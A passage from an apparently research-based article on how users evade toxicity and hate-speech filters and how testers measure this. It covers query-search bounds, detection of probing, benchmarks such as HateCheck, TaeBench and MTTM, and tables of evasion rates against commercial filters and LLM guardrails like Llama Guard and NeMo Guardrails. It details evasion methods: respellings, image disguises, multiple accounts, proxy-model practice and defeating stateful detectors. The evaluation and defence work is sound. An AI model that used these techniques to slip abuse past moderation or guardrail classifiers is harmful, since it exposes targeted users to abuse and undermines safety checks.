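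Their method looks for a passing message with near-minimal cost without mapping the filter's boundary. Suppose the blocked set is convex. Under Lowd and Meek's cost function, the messages within cost C of the preferred one form a diamond with two corners for each feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity implies that it blocks everything in between. With D features, 2D queries are therefore enough to tell whether any message within cost C can pass. The user then raises or lowers C and repeats the test.

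The whole search takes at most 2DL queries, where L is the number of times the user has to adjust C. With 1,000 features, a starting message whose cost is at most 1,000 times the minimum, and a target within 10% of the minimum, L is 7 and the limit is 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues give a faster version for large L and prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L.

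A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. If the messages the filter passes form the convex set instead, the number of queries needed by the best method in the paper grows roughly as D⁵, which is on the order of 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features.

The choice of cost function matters just as much. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) also considers the straight-line distance between two messages as the cost. If the blocked set is convex, the number of queries needed in the worst case then grows exponentially with the number of features. With 100 features, a user could need more than 10³⁷ queries to get within 10% of the minimum cost. The added-up cost is a more natural choice for text because it resembles a count of edits.

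### How far the theory reaches neural filters

The boundary of a neural filter can bend in any direction, so the blocked and passed messages may both form non-convex sets, in which case the theorems don't apply. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues list non-convex classifiers among the open problems. They suspect that no efficient method works for all of them, because a search can get stuck at a message that changes the attacker's original less than its neighbours do but far more than necessary.

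The theory also assumes that the filter stays the same throughout the search, and that the user knows the features and can submit any combination of them. In practice, the user edits text and has little control over the features a neural network computes from it.

The theorems give defenders little reassurance, because they concern finding nearly the best message an attacker could get past the filter. Someone who wants to insult a stranger needs only one version that passes and that the stranger will understand. In experiments on neural text classifiers, programs often found such versions with far fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's spammer used. *BufferSearch* (2023) compared several search methods, which averaged from about 50 to 3,300 queries per text. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) cites averages of 750 and 1,130 queries for an earlier word-replacement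 method against BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers often adapt for classification.

The BERT figures come from film reviews, which are much longer than most insults. A shorter text has fewer words to change, so the search may end sooner, but there are also fewer edits that might work. The counts show that searches against neural classifiers can be practical, but they don't predict how many queries it would take to get past a toxicity filter.

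### Does it help to hide the scores?

If a linear filter reveals its total score for every message, a user needs only D + 1 queries to calculate all its weights, as Nelson and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion*. For the four-word filter, the five queries are an empty message and each word on its own. The user could then work out the best edit for any message without further queries.

Hiding the scores therefore slows the search but doesn't stop it, since Lowd and Meek's results assume that the user sees only the filter's decision. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), who study image classifiers, say in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that rounding the scores or adding noise easily defeats attacks that depend on them. Attacks that use only the decision remain possible, but they often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.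 Text may take fewer. *TextHacker* (2022) reports successful decision-only searches against BERT with budgets of 2,000 queries or fewer.

An operator can also hide the decision from the writer, for example by leaving a blocked comment visible only to its writer. But the writer can check from a second account whether the comment appeared, as the spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiment would send messages to a test account of their own. Hiding the decision also hurts honest users, who no longer get a warning that might prompt them to rephrase.

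### Limiting queries and suspending users

A strict limit on tries works well against one person acting alone. The Coral Project's software allowed one rewording, or two tries in total. If p is 1%, the chance of success in two tries is just under 2%, compared with 63% in 100 tries. But if 10,000 people on a large site each use their two tries, about 200 of them get a toxic message through, and they can tell others how they did it.

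Looser query limits may not affect the search. *Exploiting Class Probabilities* sets a maximum of 1,000 queries per text and argues that existing defences that count queries would not detect an attack of that size.

Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail to get past the filter. Suppose the operator suspends an account after five blocked attempts. With p at 1%, each account has a 4.9% chance of success before it is suspended, so a persistent user would need about 20 accounts on average. That may be a serious obstacle if each account requires a new phone number, but probably not if an email address is enough.

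The rule also catches people who have done nothing wrong. At a false positive rate of 5%, someone who posts 100 harmless messages has a 56% chance of at least five blocks, if the errors are independent. Counting only blocks close together would lower this risk, but the errors tend to fall on the same people. Hartmann and colleagues recount that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early evaluations, and that later studies found Perspective disproportionately flagging LGBTQ+ content and African-American English. Someone whose ordinary writing triggers the filter will be blocked repeatedly, just like someone who is probing it.

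### Looking for the pattern of a search

An operator can look for the long series of near-identical queries that a search produces, rather than count failures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built such a detector for an image classifier in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It stores each account's recent queries and measures the average distance between each new query and the 50 most similar stored ones. If that distance falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

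Chen and colleagues measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered an average of 288 detections over 14,720 queries, and the other 6,377 detections over 325,200 queries. They then disguised the queries by making them look less alike, for instance by changing the brightness of each image. They tried eight such changes on one of the attacks, and even the versions that still worked triggered at least 100 detections on average.

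This is good evidence that detection can make long searches harder, but searches against text filters are much shorter. The detector compares each query with 50 earlier ones, so it can't react until an account has sent about 50, and the search in the four-word example took only six. Honest users also often send similar messages when they correct a typo, repeat a greeting or rephrase a comment after a warning.

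Users with several accounts are a problem for this defence too. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that Chen and colleagues' detector clears its records after each detection and so catches only a small share of the queries in an attack, which means a persistent user with many accounts can continue. Blacklight instead compares each query with those from all accounts. Lee and colleagues have since got past it by altering queries so that its quick comparison method fails to match similar ones.

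Making the comparison more sensitive catches more searches but also flags more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Lee and colleagues try to improve it by also checking whether each query seems to depend on the results of the previous ones. The frames of a surveillance video, for example, look alike but don't depend on the scores of earlier frames. In their tests on images, the method caught every attack sequence with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

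Even a 6% false-positive rate may be too high for a busy site. If one sequence in 1,000 comes from someone probing the filter, the operator would flag about 60 honest sequences for every probing sequence. The check might also work less well on text, because an honest person who rephrases a blocked comment is also responding to the previous result.

### Changing the filter, and practising elsewhere

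An operator can also change the filter while people are probing it. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a user learns about a filter would still help after it is retrained. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues raise the same question about filters that respond partly at random. These seem harder to evade because each query reveals less, but they note that nobody had proved it. Retraining on users' submissions is also risky. Perspective's demonstration page invited people to correct its scores, and Hosseini and colleagues warned that a user could submit false corrections to train it to treat certain insults as harmless.

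None of these measures affects someone who practises on a different model. A user can train a classifier on similar data, or download one, and test any number of variants on it, so the operator sees only the finished message. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't catch this and suggest combining it with a separate defence. How useful the practice is depends on how often an edit that gets past one filter also gets past another.

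Sometimes the practice model and the target were the same. When news sites used Perspective to screen comments, a commenter could test sentences on Perspective's demonstration page before posting, and any limit the news site set on rewordings did not apply there.

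## What do fixed test collections check, and what do they leave out?

Testers can also prepare disguised messages in advance and run every filter on the same set. Some researchers write the messages by hand, one kind of disguise at a time. Others use a program to search for edits that fool a classifier, then save the results.

### How HateCheck works

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a handwritten collection of tests for hate speech detectors. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program separately. The researchers drew on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate to list 59 things a detector might need to do. They dropped those that needed images, context or another language, and those where people disagree about the right answer, such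 as hateful jokes. This left 29 tests, of which 18 cover ways of expressing hate and 11 cover similar-looking sentences that are not hateful.

The researchers wrote most cases as templates with a blank, which they filled with one of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 cases. For 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and every other case from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

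HateCheck counts abuse as hateful only if it targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. It therefore labels "You make me sick" as non-hateful, although most toxicity filters are supposed to catch it. Anyone using HateCheck to test a toxicity filter has to relabel such cases or leave them out.

### The spelling tests

Five of the tests, with 760 cases in all, use altered spelling. Röttger and colleagues ran them on four detectors. Two were BERT classifiers trained on different sets of labelled tweets. The others were commercial filters, Perspective (using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5) and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They tested the commercial filters in December 2020 and January 2021. The last two rows of the table pool their results.

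| Share of hateful cases caught | Cases | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters ("haet") | 133 | 70% | 59% | 89% | 11% |
| Missing letters ("cancr") | 140 | 59% | 48% | 74% | 0% |
| Missing spaces ("Deathto") | 141 | 68% | 51% | 80% | 14% |
| Added spaces ("k i l l") | 173 | 44% | 38% | 74% | 23% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 173 | 48% | 44% | 68% | 16% |
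| All five spelling tests | 760 | 57% | 47% | 76% | 13% |
| All other hateful cases | 1,803 | 83% | 73% | 95% | 7% |

Nearly four years after the University of Washington test, Perspective still missed about a quarter of the respelled cases, compared with a twentieth of the other cases. The two groups contain different sentences, so spelling may not explain the whole gap.

A program that flagged everything would pass all five spelling tests, which is why the eleven non-hateful tests matter. Perspective was right about only 5 of the 133 sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. It also flagged 84% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found the same pattern in the language model Llama-3, which missed only 8% of the cases with added spaces and 6% of those with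 digits or symbols, but wrongly flagged 94% of the sentences that condemn the hate speech they quote. Part of Llama-3's success with disguised hate may come from flagging too much.

### What a pass proves

Röttger and colleagues say that a good result on a HateCheck test shows only that the detector lacks that particular weakness, and does not prove a general strength. They recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts.

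Current language models do well on HateCheck. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful cases) above 95%. But two of them missed hateful sentences about women noticeably more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. In their explanations, the models often treated the sentence about women as personal dislike and the same sentence about another group as hate speech. Giving them a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. One of the 2020 BERT classifiers had a much larger gap of the same kind.

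HateCheck's plain sentences also help explain misses on the respelled ones. Hy4 tended to miss a respelled sentence when it had also missed the plain original (correlation 0.55). Many of the misses on respelled sentences were therefore probably not due to the spelling.

A large number of test cases can make a pass look more convincing than it is. In Wang and Song's study, changing the group named in a hateful template changed the verdict on at most 10.5% of templates, so the seven versions of a template usually pass or fail together. The 133 cases with swapped letters appear to come from 19 templates. If all 133 were independent and a filter caught every one, a tester could be 95% confident that it misses less than about 2% of such messages. With only 19 independent cases, that bound would be about 15%, and the true bound is somewhere between the two.

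### Spelling tests in other languages

Some of these misspellings make no sense in other scripts. *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the collection to ten languages and 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the English sentences rather than translating them literally. The collection keeps all five spelling tests for eight languages, including Hindi, which it writes in Latin letters. For Arabic, it keeps only the test with added spaces and introduces tests with Latin characters in place of Arabic ones, repeated characters, accepted alternative spellings, and Arabizi, the alphabet that many Arabic speakers use in chat. The Mandarin tests replace a character with another that sounds the same, split a character into its components, or spell the word in Pinyin, the standard romanisation.

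The researchers tested a multilingual classifier they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Changing the script lowered its scores the most. It caught 61% of the Arabizi cases, compared with 83–86% for the other three new Arabic tests, and 77% of the Pinyin cases, compared with 88–89% for the other two Mandarin tests. Even the higher Arabic scores overstate how well the classifier works, because it also flagged more than half of the neutral Arabic sentences that merely mention a group. Röttger and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages, because the sentences differ.

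*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese but left out the spelling tests "to streamline translation". One passage suggests that three of these languages do have them, but the stated total of 22 tests per language is too low to include any. Disguised spelling appears only in the Mandarin and Singlish tests from an earlier collection for Singapore. A Thai filter could therefore get a perfect score without being tested on any misspellings.

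Ng and colleagues' results are less reassuring than their claim that recent language models have made detecting hate speech in such short texts "a trivial matter". The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores between 80 and 89 on the four new languages. (F1 combines recall with precision, and 100 is perfect.) Before further training, the models did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it.

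Writing and checking these cases takes a lot of work, so Ng and colleagues also had a language model write 19,802 more. Native speakers checked 400 of them and approved 72%. The rest were unnatural, depended on missing context, or did not match the intended label, group or test. Collections made by automated search have a similar problem.

### How a program searches for disguises

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, describe an automated search as having four parts:

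1. The goal defines success. For a toxicity filter F and an original text x that F labels toxic, the program looks for a version x′ that F labels harmless.
2. The transformation defines which edits the program may make, such as swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a word with a similar one.
3. The constraints rule out versions that stray too far from the original. For example, the program may change at most 10% of the words, and a replacement must be the same part of speech.
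4. The search method decides which edits to try, and in what order. A greedy search first hides each word in turn to see how much the score moves, then edits the words that matter most.

ToxicTrap is a set of searches for changes that make a classifier miss toxic text. The recommended version fooled two classifiers trained on the Jigsaw comments on about 99% of the texts they had previously caught, using fewer than 50 queries per text on average. It succeeded on 72% against a classifier trained on tweets. A broader search that kept several candidates at each step raised that to 90%, but needed an average of 442 queries per text instead of 48.

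These figures depend on the constraints placed on the edits, because an edit that removes the insult also gets past the filter. The program cannot directly check whether the edited text is still insulting, so it relies on proxies, such as a similarity score from another model.

### How TaeBench filters its examples

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) tried to remove failed examples from a large collection. One successful example replaced "imbecile" with "knucklehead". A failed one turned a complaint about idiots posting examples of their stupidity on Facebook into a remark about organisations posting their achievements.

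The researchers started with toxic texts from the Jigsaw comments and a set of offensive tweets. They trained three classifiers to stand in for real filters and attacked them with 25 search recipes: 20 versions of ToxicTrap and five methods from earlier research. The attacks produced 936,742 texts, two-thirds of them from ToxicTrap. Every recipe edits characters, replaces words with similar ones, or does both, so the 25 recipes cover far fewer than 25 ways of disguising toxic text.

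They then filtered the texts in four steps. After each step, three annotators judged each text in a sample of 200 on whether it was still toxic and whether a human could plausibly have written it. A fourth annotator settled disagreements.

| Stage | Texts left | Still toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 89% | 80% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 89% | 82% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 89% | 81% |
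| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 88% | 85% |
| Text judged non-toxic removed | 264,672 | 94% | 86% |

The last step keeps a text only if two models, a prompted Mistral 7B and a smaller classifier, both label it toxic. This improves the labels but also discards roughly 100,000 toxic texts, since the human estimates put the number of toxic texts at about 353,000 before this step and 249,000 after it. The discarded texts probably include many of the best disguises, because a disguise that hides abuse from those two models may also hide it from other filters.

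The naturalness check may also remove deliberate disguises. The annotators had to consider whether the author seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to hide the meaning, and a classifier trained on their judgements then removed 23,266 texts. "St.upid" looks unnatural by that standard, but people use spellings like this to get past filters.

### How four filters did on TaeBench

Zhu and colleagues ran four widely used filters on the finished collection. The search had never queried these filters, so the experiment tests whether edits that fool one classifier also fool another. The researchers also used the search in reverse, editing harmless texts until a stand-in classifier flagged them. The table gives the results for texts based on the Jigsaw comments. Its last column averages each filter's accuracy on the perturbed toxic and perturbed harmless texts, so chance is 50%.

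| Filter | Original toxic texts missed | Perturbed toxic texts missed | Perturbed harmless texts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (original 7B version) | 44% | 77% | 3% | 60% |
| Detoxify ("unbiased" version) | 9% | 36% | 81% | 41% |
| OpenAI Moderation (text-moderation-007) | 24% | 22% | 33% | 72% |
| NeMo Guardrails (with GPT-3.5-turbo) | not reported | 9% | 60% | 65% |

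NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for screening chatbots, missed the fewest toxic texts but also flagged 60% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard flagged fewer harmless texts but missed more toxic ones. It missed 44% of the toxic texts before anyone edited them, so evasion accounts for only part of its 77% miss rate. It may also use a different definition of harm, one that doesn't cover every rude comment.

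OpenAI's filter missed slightly fewer perturbed texts than originals, but this comparison hides some of the harm the edits did to detection, because the selection of perturbed texts favored ones that are easier to detect. They come only from comments that a stand-in classifier had caught, and they then had to pass two more toxicity checks. The originals include borderline comments that would have failed those checks. On the tweets, where the selection was similar, OpenAI's miss rate rose from 25% to 36%.

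Labelling errors matter most for NeMo Guardrails, the filter with the fewest misses. The human estimate is that about 6% of the final texts, give or take three percentage points, are not toxic. If NeMo Guardrails correctly let all of those through, they would account for about six of the nine percentage points in its miss rate. They make little difference to Llama Guard's result.

These filters are old versions, so the figures are weak evidence of what their successors would miss today. The harmless texts are also unusual, because the search selected for texts that cause false alarms. The filters would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary harmless messages.

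### Retraining on the collection

Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers on part of TaeBench and tested them on the rest. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, missed 75% of the perturbed toxic texts when trained only on the ordinary Jigsaw comments. Adding that part of TaeBench to its training data reduced this to 15%, but the share of perturbed harmless texts it wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 75%.

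| Added to DistilBERT's training | Perturbed toxic texts missed | Perturbed harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary Jigsaw comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 56% | 81.4 |
| Unfiltered search output | 17% | 76% | 79.2 |
| TaeBench | 15% | 75% | 80.4 |
| TaeBench and as many perturbed harmless texts | 16% | 53% | 82.0 |

The classifier had probably learned to associate signs of editing with abuse, since nearly all the edited texts in its training were toxic. Adding an equal number of perturbed harmless texts removed the extra false alarms and hardly reduced recall. Detoxify showed the same effect. Its misses fell from 54% to 23%, but its false alarms rose from 2% to 23%, and balanced training brought them down to 4%. The ordinary Jigsaw test barely revealed this problem, because F1 changed by at most about two points in every case. Careful filtering of the examples mattered less,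 since the unfiltered output reduced DistilBERT's misses almost as much.

The paper describes this as protection against "unseen attacks", but the test texts came from the same 25 recipes as the training texts, and from searches against other classifiers. Bespalov and colleagues tested ToxicTrap harder by running the search again on the retrained classifier. The search's success rate against the tweet classifier fell from 72% to 11%, so that classifier's improvement extended beyond a fixed list of old examples.

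### What fixed collections leave out

A fixed collection cannot show how often people use each disguise. Real comments collected where no filter is running are a poor guide, because people there have little reason to disguise abuse, as Kurita and colleagues noted about the Jigsaw data. HateCheck uses invented cases, so its authors chose the mix. Respelled sentences make up 30% of its hateful cases, and Perspective's overall recall of 89.5% depends on that proportion. Scores on the separate tests are therefore more useful than the overall score.

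Developers can also train on a published test. Röttger and colleagues suggest writing extra training examples that resemble the HateCheck cases a detector gets wrong, though they warn that these may introduce new biases. The extra examples may well improve the detector, but its next HateCheck score will no longer show how it handles disguises it wasn't trained on. Developers may also train on a test by accident. HateCheck is public on GitHub, so its sentences may have ended up in the training text of the language models that Wang and Song tested. Nobody has shown that this raised the models' scores, but the possibility can't be ruled out from the scores alone.

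Fixed collections also become outdated. Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck's sentences in three weeks at the end of 2020, so it has no code words coined since then. They acknowledge that it cannot test how filters cope with changing language, and point to collections that researchers keep rebuilding. TaeBench can become outdated for a different reason, because its edits came from searches for weaknesses in BERT-type classifiers. A language model that reads the same text may have different weaknesses, which those searches could not find.

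Finally, average recall can hide a variant that gets past the filter. Swapping neighbouring letters in "idiot" gives four misspellings. Suppose every insult in a collection has four such misspellings. One filter catches three of the four for every insult, while another catches all four for three quarters of the insults and none for the rest. Testing one randomly chosen misspelling per insult would give both filters a recall of about 75%. But someone who tries all four misspellings can get every insult past the first filter and only a quarter of them past the second.

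TaeBench's results have the same ambiguity. It has 38,539 Jigsaw test texts, but the Jigsaw test data contained only 8,909 toxic comments, so many of the texts must share a source comment. NeMo Guardrails missed about 3,400 of the texts. These could be single variants of 3,400 different comments, or many variants of a few hundred. Reporting the share of comments with at least one variant that the filter missed would resolve the ambiguity without new tests.

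### Why testers still use them

Fixed collections work well for comparing filters because every filter gets the same texts. A search finds different texts for each filter, and its success also depends on how many queries the tester can make. Searches are also slow. Running the 20 ToxicTrap recipes against one Jigsaw classifier took about 30 hours for the toxic texts and 406 hours for the harmless ones. Once the texts have been collected, another tester can run a new filter on them without repeating the search.

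Fixed test collections also help developers find the cause of a failure. HateCheck's separate tests can show that a filter detects insults with swapped letters but not with added spaces, while a low overall score on real comments doesn't show what to fix. Every spelling test should also include harmless messages with the same edits, to check whether the filter recognizes disguised insults or just reacts to odd spelling. HateCheck's five spelling tests lack such messages.

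Running the same test collection before and after an update can reveal damage the developers weren't looking for. When Ng and colleagues trained open models on more hate speech, Gemma's F1 score rose from 83 to 89 in Vietnamese but fell from 77 to 65 in Mandarin. They suspect the new training data had too few of the disguised spellings that appear in the Mandarin tests.

An improved score after an update, such as Perspective's retraining, is harder to interpret. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) revisits an earlier study that perturbed hate speech written by language models and tested it on filters including Perspective and OpenAI's. Perspective's developers and OpenAI had acknowledged the original results, and the new study tests whether their filters have become more robust. It first repeats the original measurement, then draws new samples of hate speech, and then uses texts from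 other language models. If a filter blocks the old examples but misses the new ones, its developers have probably fixed how it handles those examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

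## What would make a perturbation dataset comprehensive?

Even one insult has more spellings than a collection could usefully hold. Developers could therefore fix a filter's handling of the examples in a much bigger collection and still not fix the weakness behind them.

### Counting the spellings of one word

The word "stupid" has six letters and five gaps between them. Suppose a writer can keep each letter or replace it with one of three look-alikes, such as "5" for "s", and can put a full stop in any gap. Each letter has four options and each gap has two, so the word has 4⁶ × 2⁵ = 131,072 forms. A message with two such words has 131,072², or about 17 billion, combinations of forms. Testing them all at 100 queries a second would take more than five years.

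Most of these forms contain so many edits that few people could read them. Only 23 have one edit, 235 have two and 1,405 have three. Even so, a list of 3,000 insults of this length would need 774,000 entries to include every form with one or two edits, and those entries would cover only look-alikes and full stops. Some families have an unlimited number of forms, since a writer can always add another "u" to "stuupid".

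### Stating the requirement as a rule

A tester can instead state what should be true of all the forms at once. Let E(x) be the permitted edits of a toxic text x, meaning those that leave it clearly toxic to a human reader. A filter f with threshold t is robust if

f(e(x)) > t for every toxic text x and every edit e in E(x).

In words, the label stays toxic whatever permitted edit the writer makes. People have to check which edits belong in E(x), as TaeBench's annotators did, because an edit that removes the insult should change the label. Harmless texts need a matching rule that their label stays harmless, because a filter that flags everything would satisfy the first rule alone.

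A single miss shows that a filter doesn't catch every perturbed insult, but no number of catches can show that it does, because testers can only try a sample of the possible edits. That sample reveals little about edits unlike the ones in it. A filter that deletes full stops before scoring will catch "st.upid" but may still miss "stuipd", so the sample needs many kinds of perturbation. It also needs edits of different strengths, because a filter may recognise a word with one changed letter but not with three. The choice of word to edit matters too, since respelling "you" in "you are stupid" leaves the insult intact and tests very little.

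Combinations of edits need their own examples because defences that work against single edits can fail when the edits are combined. A spelling corrector that can repair one wrong letter may not recognise the word once a full stop has also split it in two. The dataset would also need to cover edits that exist only in certain languages, and text in pictures, which a filter has to read before it can score.

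### Finding the families in real messages

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) started from real messages to find out which edits people use. It applied metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for cases where testers can't work out the right answer for every input but know how the answers to two related inputs should compare. A rule about such a pair is called a metamorphic relation. In *MTTM*, each relation names a kind of edit that must not change the label.

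The researchers drew 2,000 messages at random from four sources: English hate speech on Twitter, spam texts reported to a British forum, comments on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and a set of abusive Chinese sentences. Three annotators judged whether each message was toxic, a label that included malicious advertising and pornography, and whether its writer had disguised it on purpose. By majority vote, they labeled 1,476 messages toxic and 121 of those (8%) deliberately disguised.

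The researchers derived eleven metamorphic relations from these 121 messages. The table gives the share of the disguised messages that used each kind of edit, and how often three commercial filters missed abusive messages edited that way.

| Edit | Share of disguised messages | Google (Perspective) | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word with a similar sound ("nite" for "night") | 36.4% | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
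| Abbreviation | 15.7% | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Word from another language | 14.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Extra characters: symbols | 13.2% (with letters) | 57.1% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Extra characters: letters | (see above) | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| Look-alike character | 12.3% | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Character masked with an asterisk | 7.4% | 50.8% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Space inside a word | 6.6% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
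| Character split in two ("VV" for "W") | 5.0% | 30.9% | 16.3% | 52.7% |
| Swapped characters | 4.1% | 64.3% | 10.2% | 54.8% |
| Harmless sentences around the message | 2.5% | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Characters merged ("m" for "rn") | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shares add up to 119%, presumably because some messages contained more than one disguise.

The software made the test messages by taking the 20 words most typical of toxic text in each dataset and editing them by each rule in turn. Two annotators rated 1,100 of the results from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for how realistic the edit was. The researchers then sent each filter edited versions of messages it had originally caught. They call the share it missed the error-finding rate, which is the attack success rate excluding messages the filter missed before editing.

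*MTTM* reports error-finding rates of up to 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu (52.2% in the detailed results) and 82.5% for Huawei. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. The maximums for Baidu and Huawei come from malicious advertising. On abuse, the most effective single relation got 38% of messages past Baidu and 77.4% past Huawei. The filters probably also faced different languages, since the message counts suggest that the researchers tested Google in English and the other two in Chinese.

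Leaving out messages that a filter missed before they were edited isolates the effect of the edits, but it can make a weak filter look better than it is. Huawei caught only 598 of 1,515 unedited abusive messages, compared with 985 for Baidu. Google caught 1,306 of 1,633.

Google's highest rate was for abbreviations, but initials can hide an insult from readers as well as from the filter. The toxicity rating of 4.51 is an average over all the relations, so it doesn't show whether the abbreviated messages were still clearly abusive.

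The spread within each column is better evidence than the maximums. A test that used only added spaces would have given Baidu and Huawei a perfect score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commercial filters strip out unusual symbols before scoring, and they cite a Baidu patent that describes such a step. That step would remove one family of edits but leave sound-alike words unchanged.

Editing all the target words in a message got more messages past the filters than editing half. Pairing a character-level edit with a word-level one raised Google's error-finding rate on pornography to 66.4%, when no single edit had exceeded 51.6%. On abuse, however, the pairs reached 75.1%, less than abbreviations alone, so a tester can't work out the rate for a combination from the rates for its parts.

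The researchers then added 300 of the messages that had fooled a BERT classifier to its training data. Retraining reduced the error-finding rates from between 12% and 81.4% to between 0% and 5.9%, while accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. But the second test used the same eleven relations as the retraining, so it cannot show how the classifier would handle other relations. All 300 added messages were toxic, so the classifier may have learned to flag odd spelling in general, as DistilBERT did after training on TaeBench.

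### The same message as a picture

A writer can also avoid a text filter by posting a screenshot. Many of the same researchers studied this in a follow-up, *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). They collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, Weibo and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba, and annotators judged 240 of them to be both toxic and deliberately disguised. These 240 images used 21 methods of disguise. Nearly half (46.3%) had scribbles over the text, 14.9% ran the text from right to left, and 14.6% blurred it.

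In March 2023 the researchers tested all 21 methods on services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Google's service missed none of the abusive pictures when the whole picture was rotated, but missed all of them when each character was rotated separately. Baidu's missed every rotated picture and none of those with lines through the text. All the reported rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 pictures per method. If there were 50, a reported miss rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

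Every service missed all the test pictures for at least one method, but these methods were often rare in the original sample. Scribbling, by far the most common, got 6% of abusive pictures past Google and 34% past Alibaba and Baidu. Some of the most successful methods also barely meet the requirement that people can still read the message. Mirrored pictures got past nearly every service, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most readers would have to flip them back with photo software.

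The services had detected 97.8% of 150 ordinary hateful, pornographic and advertising images, but this is an imperfect baseline because those images were not plain pictures of the same sentences. The test with an unusual font is a better baseline. Google missed only 2% of the abusive pictures in that test, so it could evidently read text in images, and the disguises probably explain most of its failures.

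Retraining helped less with pictures than it had with text. The researchers retrained a research system that extracts the words from a picture and then classifies them. The rates at which tests found errors in the system fell from between 44% and 100% to between 4% and 36%, and mirrored pictures were still the hardest.

### Spellings that people write and spellings that programs make

A tester who knows the families of perturbations still needs examples of each. Programs can generate any number of examples, but people may never write most of them. *Perturbations in the Wild* presents ANTHRO, a program that instead collects spellings from text people have already written. It extracted over 600,000 perturbations from more than 18 million texts in nine datasets, including tweets, Reddit and Wikipedia comments, and search queries.

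ANTHRO groups words by sound, because a respelled word usually sounds like the original. It builds on Soundex, an old method for matching surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also treats look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same character, and it can keep more than one letter at the start.

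The paper illustrates the lookup with two short sentences, one containing "dirty" and the other "dirrrty":

1. ANTHRO keeps the first two letters of "dirty", D and I. It turns R into 6 and T into 3, ignores the Y and fills the last place with a zero, which gives the code DI630.
2. "Dirrrty" gets the same code, because a run of the same consonant counts once. ANTHRO stores both words under DI630.
3. When someone looks up "dirty", ANTHRO fetches everything under DI630 and keeps the words within a chosen edit distance, the number of letters that one would have to add, remove or replace.
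4. "Dirrrty" is two added letters away. With a limit of two, ANTHRO returns it, and with a limit of one it doesn't.

Keeping more letters at the start and lowering the limit gives fewer wrong matches but also finds fewer real respellings. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) points out that the method wrongly counts "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other. The method also covers only English.

The researchers checked whether people write the variants that earlier attack programs produce. They made every variant they could of more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. For five very common offensive words, they also checked which variants at least 50 different people had used on Reddit.

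| Program | How it changes words | Found in news comments | Found on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Imitates typing errors | 7.1% | 51.6% (126 of 244) |
| VIPER | Adds accents to letters | 0.13% | 3.2% (1 of 31) |
| DeepWordBug | Uses look-alike characters | 0.27% | 0% (0 of 31) |
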